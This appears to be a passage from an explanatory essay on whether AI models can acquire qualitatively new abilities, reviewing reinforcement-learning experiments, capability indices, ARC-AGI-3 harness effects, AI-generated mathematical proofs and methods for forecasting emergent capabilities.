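The experiment most relevant to small gains compared two models of about the same size. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to play Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by subtracting 25 from 30, adding 3 and multiplying by 4.

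Both models performed poorly at first and went through 250 rounds of the same reinforcement learning. After about 30 rounds, Qwen began to write much longer answers and get more of them right. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

The researchers looked for four habits in what the models wrote: checking a result, backtracking from a dead end, setting an intermediate goal, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already did all four more often than Llama before the training began. Size didn't explain the difference, since even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters seldom backtracked.

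They then gave Llama some examples of Countdown reasoning that showed these habits and repeated the reinforcement learning, and this time Llama matched Qwen. Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholder text didn't help, so the benefit came from the habits rather than the extra room to compute. They also gave Llama 8.3 million tokens of ordinary mathematical text, rewritten to keep the checking and backtracking it contained. This also closed the gap, with a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens used to pretrain a modern model.

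This is about as close as anyone has come to showing that a small addition can determine whether a model improves rapidly. The addition did almost nothing by itself and helped only when further training built on it. Some people suppose that roughly the same thing happened when apes became slightly better at learning from one another. The gain here was much more modest than language, since an ordinary program can quickly solve a Countdown puzzle by trying every combination, and people already had the habits involved.

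Reinforcement learning can still lead models to some solutions that weren't in their training. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown solved larger puzzles using new arrangements of operations. The models first mastered balanced arrangements, where the two halves can be worked out separately, as in (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*), but remained unreliable on some lopsided ones. They were apparently inventing in a modest way, by reusing parts of old solutions in new arrangements.

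### Where a new strategy would have to come from

A tightly controlled experiment suggests why small models rarely get further. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used arithmetic on a clock with 11 hours and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols, so that a 1.5-billion-parameter model couldn't rely on arithmetic it had already learned. In some problems the model had to find the result of applying a list of operations to a starting number, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number.

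A model can solve either kind of problem forwards or backwards. For example, the problem might be to find the number that becomes 8 when multiplied by 3 and then increased by 4. Working forwards, the model can call the number *x*, write 3*x* + 4 = 8, and solve the equation. Working backwards, it can subtract 4 from 8 and then undo the multiplication. Both methods give 5, which is correct because 3 × 5 + 4 is 19, and 19 is 8 on this clock.

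The researchers showed some models only forward solutions, some only backward ones, and some a mixture. All three groups got about 80% of short problems right. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward models levelled off at about 60% and the backward models at about 50%, while the models that had seen both methods reached at least 95%. The mixed models had learned which method suited which problem. None of the models trained on one method invented the other, even though doing so would have raised the reward.

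Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) connect this to the scoring formula in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Problems that a model always fails would teach it the most, but there are no successful attempts to reward. The researchers trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. When they added a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at the edge of each model's ability before each of three rounds, the share rose by 9.8 points over the original models.

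Twenty problems at a time is a very small intervention for an effect of that size. But it relied on a teacher that could already solve the problems, and the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to learn from. That model would need human experts, a lucky attempt, or problems that get harder gradually enough that some attempts always succeed.

Reinforcement learning has produced strategies new to people in the board game Go, where programs improved by playing against themselves. One side wins every game, so a program always has a success to learn from, even if both sides play badly. A program working on an unsolved mathematics problem may never produce a correct solution to learn from. It is hard to tell from the experiments so far whether the largest companies have found a substitute for this guaranteed success, because the experiments mostly used far smaller models and much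 less training than those companies use.

### A faster climb without a step

Scores from the largest models are indirect evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and o1, an early reasoning model, scored 142.3 in December 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, scored 167 in September 2026.

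In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. The pace has since been steady, with the index rising 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, or about 16 a year.

Reasoning models probably account for some of the acceleration, though the first of them arrived a few months after April 2024, and spending on AI was also growing quickly. The index began to rise faster, but it did not jump. If a small improvement had suddenly made a model better at almost everything, that model should stand far above the trend, but no model in the index does.

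An index like this can hide smaller jumps. If a hundred skills each appeared overnight, but on different dates, their average would still rise smoothly. The index also consists of tests that people wrote and can mark. Its steady trend is therefore good evidence that no general leap has happened in abilities people already test, but provides little evidence about other abilities.

### One model, two scores

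Scores on a single test can rise much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI system in a series of small game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. All these scores come from versions of the test set-up meant to treat every company's model alike.

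Scores rose from almost nothing to nearly two-thirds in under six months. This may partly be a threshold effect, since solving an environment takes many moves and small improvements in each could compound. But July's score was about halfway between the other two, so the rise was steep but had at least one intermediate step. The three models also came from different companies and differed by much more than one small change.

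ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard one, which is the same for every company's model. The same day, it scored 99.9% with the other, which used features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. Astra's parameters were the same in both tests.

That gap shows how a list of scores can mislead someone looking for jumps in ability. Anyone who compared March's 0.50% with September's 99.9% would credit the model with an improvement that came partly from the software around it. The gap also shows that a harness can matter as much as many months of progress in the models. Someone who had tested Astra only on the standard harness would have thought a third of the problems were still too hard for it, but it could solve nearly all of them with better management of its notes.

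Finding out how much the harness can do alone would require testing older models with it. If their scores barely changed, Astra must have some ability they lack that lets it use the harness. Either way, people solve these environments easily, so a perfect score means a machine has matched an ability people already have.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

Research mathematics is a better place to look for something beyond that, because nobody knows the answers in advance. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or whether the equations can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium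 Prize Problems* (2026), the result is that the equations can sometimes break down, or "blow up".

OpenAI says 10,000 copies of the system worked on the problem for 88 hours (TechSpot, *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*, 2026). If they all ran the whole time, their combined running time was about a century.

Two weeks later, mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own work, thought it could help the field after serious rewriting, but said it "doesn't teach us much" as it stands. Until experts extract the proof's ideas,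 they can't say with much confidence whether those ideas are new.

Some of the circumstances suggest that the proof came from pushing known methods very hard. Human mathematicians were closing in on a solution, and Martin Hairer of EPFL told NPR that everyone agreed this would be the next of the seven problems to be solved. The proof's origin is also disputed. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumours about it circulated among mathematicians before the announcement, and that OpenAI has denied all the allegations. The origin matters for fairness, and also because it affects how much of the reasoning to attribute to the machine.

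The second batch of results may be more informative than the famous one. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, which it says solve or make significant progress on hundreds of open problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to roughly one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of them. Nearly every result came from one copy of the model answering one prompt, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

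Many of these proofs are now in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each line of a proof for errors. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the method is new. The other manuscripts still need human review, and OpenAI says that the results it hasn't formalised could contain errors, according to The Next Web. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results. OpenAI has published figures for the problems attempted and the computing used, so readers can see the failures as well as the successes, which is unusual for a company's announcement.

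Lean would also allow a version of Yue and colleagues' experiment on problems that matter. OpenAI could give the model from before reinforcement learning thousands of attempts at the same 4,000 problems and use Lean to check for valid proofs. That earlier model might do surprisingly well on short proofs, but it would probably fail on long ones because its mistakes would compound over so many steps. The model behind these proofs can therefore very likely do things that were impossible in practice before reinforcement learning.

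The case for a qualitatively new ability is much weaker when the models are compared with mathematicians. Solving hundreds of open problems at three hours each is remarkably fast, and few people could solve even one. But a very large department of good mathematicians who never tired would have the same speed and breadth, and nothing in the results so far requires more than that. A more convincing sign would be a proof that passes Lean's checks but that specialists still can't follow after years of rewriting and explanation. Specialists have had the Navier–Stokes proof for about a month, which is too short a time to judge it by that test.

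## Whether a new ability could be predicted

Predicting a new ability can mean three different things. A forecaster might predict when an ability that people can already describe will arrive, such as the year in which a model will first run a company's accounts unaided. A forecaster might also predict that some ability nobody has described will appear, or what that undescribed ability would let a system do. Nearly all the successful forecasts so far have been of the first kind.

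### Why prediction might be impossible

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because we cannot know today what we will discover only tomorrow. Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with a Stone Age man who predicts that someone will invent the wheel. When a friend asks what a wheel is, he has to describe its rim, spokes and axle, which amounts to inventing it.

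If a new kind of reasoning is a method, Popper's argument applies to it, because anyone who could describe the method in full would already have it. But the argument rules out only a full description, so someone might still predict roughly when the method will appear. When biologists began the Human Genome Project in 1990, they didn't yet know the sequence, but they expected to finish by 2005, and they finished in 2003.

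Sometimes people can predict part of what a discovery will be. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to predict an element with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 6. Gallium, which a French chemist discovered four years later, has an atomic weight of about 70 and a density of 5.9. Mendeleev could do this because his table showed where an element was missing, and nobody has a comparable table of abilities.

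A related argument is that a mind without an ability may lack the terms to describe it. No ape could have specified language, because the specification would have required language. People, however, can describe an ability by the problems it would solve, without knowing how it would solve them. For example, they can state the task of factoring a 600-digit number within an hour, although no ordinary computer can do it by any known method. The argument is therefore convincing only for abilities that would solve problems people cannot state.

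An outside observer who already had language could have described the ability before the apes' descendants gained it. Over two million years, the observer would have seen brains grow and toolmaking come to involve more steps. But elephants and whales have larger brains than people and never began to talk, so the observer would have needed a way to tell which growing brain mattered. Even an observer who picked the right species could have been wrong about the date by hundreds of thousands of years. Language had precursors, but they are much easier to pick out now than they would have been then.

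*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known argument about AI in particular. A model's loss falls so regularly with more computing power and data that developers can plan around it, but specific abilities can arrive abruptly. The paper compares this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves. For example, in a series of models Google trained to write computer programs, a hundredfold increase in size made very little difference, but then doubling the size from 68 to 138 billion parameters raised the share of programs that worked from 6% to 13%.

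This describes what forecasters could do in 2022 and doesn't prove that they could never do better. Havlík goes further and considers it practically impossible to predict when a neural network will gain an ability. He compares networks to chaotic systems such as the weather, in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones. But meteorologists deal with chaos by taking new measurements every day, and researchers can likewise measure a network partway through training.

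Ganguli and colleagues' other point, which is harder to answer, is that a language model accepts any input, so nobody may notice an ability in a finished model until someone happens to type the right request. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and an existing model's score rose from 18% to 79%. The model could already solve most of these problems before anyone tried that prompt, so a forecast that still placed the ability in the future would have been wrong.

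### Forecasting from models that still fail

Once models have begun to succeed at a task, a forecaster can extend the curve. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, attempted the harder case in which every available model does no better than guessing. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on examples of one task. Their method has five steps:

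1. Take copies of a small model saved at different points in its pretraining, and record the loss of each copy.
2. Fine-tune the copies on the task, using all the available examples for some and progressively fewer for others.
3. For each number of examples, plot the score against the pretraining loss. The score stays flat and then begins to rise, and the bend marks the loss at which the ability appears. With more examples, the bend moves towards weaker models.
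4. Fit a curve that describes how the bend moves.
5. Extend the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

The curve in step 4 is

E = k × (log D)<sup>α</sup> + C,

where E is the loss at the bend, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are chosen to fit the data. Suppose that α is 1 and that the bend comes at a loss of 2.2 with 4,000 examples, 2.1 with 1,000 and 2.0 with 250. Each time the number of examples falls to a quarter, the bend moves down by 0.1, so with five examples it should come at about 1.7. A developer could then estimate how much more training would bring the loss down to 1.7.

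The researchers used a model with 3 billion parameters to predict when versions with 7 and 13 billion would begin to succeed on four tests: MMLU, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, a test of everyday knowledge, and a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. All four predictions came within 0.1 of the loss at which the larger models began to succeed. The researchers then discarded the most advanced copies of the small model to see how early they could have predicted this. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could predict success using models trained with about a quarter of the compute that success required. On the other two tests, they needed about half. If developers quadrupled their training compute every year, this would give about a year's warning for MMLU and GSM8K and about six months' for the other two.

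A margin of 0.1 in loss can also cover a wide range of model sizes. Snell and colleagues tried the method on a set of hard programming problems, of which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear when the loss fell by a further 0.15, which they estimated would take a model more than four times as large, with about 325 billion parameters. Smaller models need a smaller increase in size to reduce their loss by the same amount. Meta never released a 325-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, so nobody could check the prediction.

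Developers can predict improvement in an ability from much smaller models when those models already have some of it. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted some results of this kind from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. A fourfold difference in compute gives very little warning by comparison, and predicting across even that difference required a training set of problems with known answers.

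### Forecasting from models that already exist

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 public models on eight standard tests instead of training their own models. They found that three combinations of these scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, which accounted for nearly 80%, was roughly a measure of general ability. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming.

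To make a forecast, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating these three numbers to a model's score on some other task. They fitted it using only weaker models, then used it to predict the scores of stronger ones. They tested this on several tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. With dozens of models instead of a handful, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves, and the researchers could often predict where the steep part would come. In May 2024 they published predictions for models that didn't exist yet. By September they could check them against 20 new models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions held up well.

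This is strong evidence that people can predict some abilities that once seemed unpredictable. But the method works only if there is a test of the ability and some of the weaker models already score slightly above chance on it. The three numbers also come from only eight tests, so they might not change if a model gained an ability that none of those tests required.

### How often the curves hold

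Other researchers have found such forecasts much less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, scores fell, changed direction, jumped, or followed no clear trend. Small differences in how researchers set up a test could also alter the trend. On one test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which offered more answer choices and differed in other ways.

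Some of the trouble may come from careless experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are very sensitive to training settings, such as how large each adjustment to the parameters is. When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no regular relationship between size and loss. With 256 combinations, they found an accurate one. But even a perfect forecast of loss still has to be translated into a forecast of abilities. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes doing this with an easier task that small models can already do and whose scores tend to rise before scores on the harder task. According to the survey, abilities that appear suddenly are harder to predict than others, but still partly predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which trains a network to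 make the forecasts, still calls reliable prediction a challenge.

Developers can also change how they train models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models to estimate the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. On four of six tests, this boundary held to within two percentage points for models released in the following months. But on hard mathematics problems, newer models kept exceeding it. A forecast based on pretraining compute alone would have missed that improvement.

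Looking inside a network could give earlier warning of a new ability than its scores do. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared random seeds and found that the timing of an ability depends partly on chance. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint, Howe (2026) therefore tried to forecast separately for each training run when a simple form of copying would appear. For example, if "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once in a text, a network with this ability can predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears. Earlier research had shown that networks first develop a component that tracks which token came just before each one, and Howe used this component as the warning sign.

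In 30 small networks that differed only in their seeds, the copying ability appeared between rounds 5,650 and 7,400 of training. The component typically appeared 975 rounds earlier, and the networks developed it in almost exactly the same order as they learned to copy. Training loss predicted the order equally well, but typically only 50 rounds in advance. Howe then tested the rule, without changing it, on two sets of ten networks with different designs or data. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-round window in 19 of the 20 networks.

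In the same paper, Howe invented a language in which the component was useful for something other than copying, and trained ten networks that could not learn to copy. All ten developed the component anyway, so the rule gave ten false alarms. Requiring a second sign at the same time removed them. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, also more than doubled the delay between the component and the ability. A rule that the component appears about 84% of the way to the ability worked better. If the component appeared at round 4,000, this rule would predict copying at about round 4,750.

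Howe knew which ability to look for and which component came before it. Snell and colleagues had examples of each task with the correct answers, and Ruan and colleagues had scores from weaker models. None of these methods can predict when an ability that nobody has described will appear, because there is no measure of that ability to plot.

### The record of past forecasts

Forecasts of scores on known tests have a mixed record. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues) predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best AI systems would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. The paper first used release dates to predict how highly people would rate future models in direct comparisons, then estimated test scores from those ratings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 81% in late 2025,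 so the forecast was reasonably close but slightly too high.

The test turned out to be a poor way to settle the question. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems (16% of the test), rejected some correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A system could therefore lose marks for correct work, and a score of 87% might have partly reflected answers it had seen in training. Flaws like these make a forecast hard to check, even when it names a specific ability.

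Experts have more often underestimated AI progress. For *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a panel to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than predicted. The problems change over time, so a later set could be harder, and panel members disagreed widely. But FRI had also found in 2025 that experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, underestimated progress on three earlier tests.

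These errors are a reason to expect known abilities to arrive sooner than the median expert does. They are much weaker evidence that an ability nobody has described will appear, because the experts misjudged how fast AI would improve on a test rather than overlooking a kind of reasoning.

The history of technology gives some idea of how often progress jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the research group AI Impacts searched 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly brought more progress on some measure than another century of the earlier trend would have. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* also counts jumps that stood out less clearly from the earlier trend, and reports that 15 of 38 trends had at least one jump worth a century or more.

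The researchers chose cases in which they suspected a jump, so the rate among ordinary technological trends is probably much lower than a quarter or a third. Some of the jumps also mattered little. The Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War, sent shells far higher than any earlier weapon but had little military effect.

Other jumps would have been less surprising to someone watching a different measure. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic without stopping in about 16 hours, when the fastest liners took more than four days. Crossing times fell suddenly, but aircraft had been faster than ships for years and only lacked the range, which had been growing. A British newspaper had offered a prize for the first non-stop crossing in 1913, so at least some people expected it. For AI, the equivalent would be finding the one thing that prevents a system from using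 an ability it otherwise has, but that again requires knowing which ability to look for.

The study is least informative about the appearance of qualitatively new abilities, which matters most here. Such an ability would begin when a measure first rises above zero. AI Impacts treats that moment separately from a jump in an existing trend, because everything that starts at zero must leave it at some point. Before anyone could speak, for example, there was no record of slow progress in speaking from which to predict a jump.

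Researchers also disagree about which curve to extend. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Soares argues that the important change is likely to be a new system that improves much faster than earlier ones, rather than a sudden leap during one system's training. His example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose designers rebuilt the earlier AlphaGo instead of just training it for longer. Grace replied that she already counts it as a jump when a new system does much better than the last, so the two may disagree more about how likely a jump is than about what counts as one. Soares's point is still a problem for forecasters who extrapolate from a family of similar models, because a system with a different design may not follow their curve.

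### Signs that do not require a name

Even if nobody can describe an ability beforehand, researchers can look for effects that known abilities do not explain, such as a large gain across unrelated tasks without new training data or extra compute to account for it. Zhang and colleagues' boundary gives one way to measure such gains. About 2 in every 100 new models should exceed it by chance. If 20 in 100 did, on tests as different as mathematics, story puzzles and general knowledge, something other than pretraining compute must have changed. Zhang and colleagues note that a qualitatively new way to train or design models would show up this way.

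Most such alarms would have ordinary causes. The models might have seen the test questions in training, or become better at following instructions and giving answers in the required format. Newer models passed the old boundary in mathematics, most likely because developers had learned to train for mathematics. To rule out these explanations, researchers would need to write new questions, remove instructions about format, and compare models trained on the same data. A gain that remained after these checks would deserve attention even if nobody could explain it.

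A proof that specialists can check but not follow would be more direct evidence, unless it is badly written or very long. To find out, researchers could ask specialists to study the proof for a year and then use its method on a related problem. Success would show that people can learn the method. If the specialists repeatedly failed, even with a clear rewritten version and help from the model, that would suggest the method depends on something people can't easily acquire. This test is slow, and several newer models could come out before anyone knew the result.

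Large gains from small changes in a model's harness, like those on ARC-AGI-3, are quicker to detect. Developers could look for them by varying a model's instructions, tools and notes before releasing it. This would help them find abilities that the model already has but nobody has noticed, the problem Ganguli and colleagues described. In most cases, though, the change would only let the model use a familiar ability more reliably.

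All three signs would appear only after training had produced the ability, though they could still give warning before a company released the model. Researchers would need a signal inside the network that did not depend on a particular task to get earlier warning. Howe tried such a signal, which used no information about correct answers, on small networks that showed grokking. At first it seemed to give 34,200 rounds' notice, but it gave false alarms on new networks, and Howe found that it had mostly been detecting changes he had made to the training.
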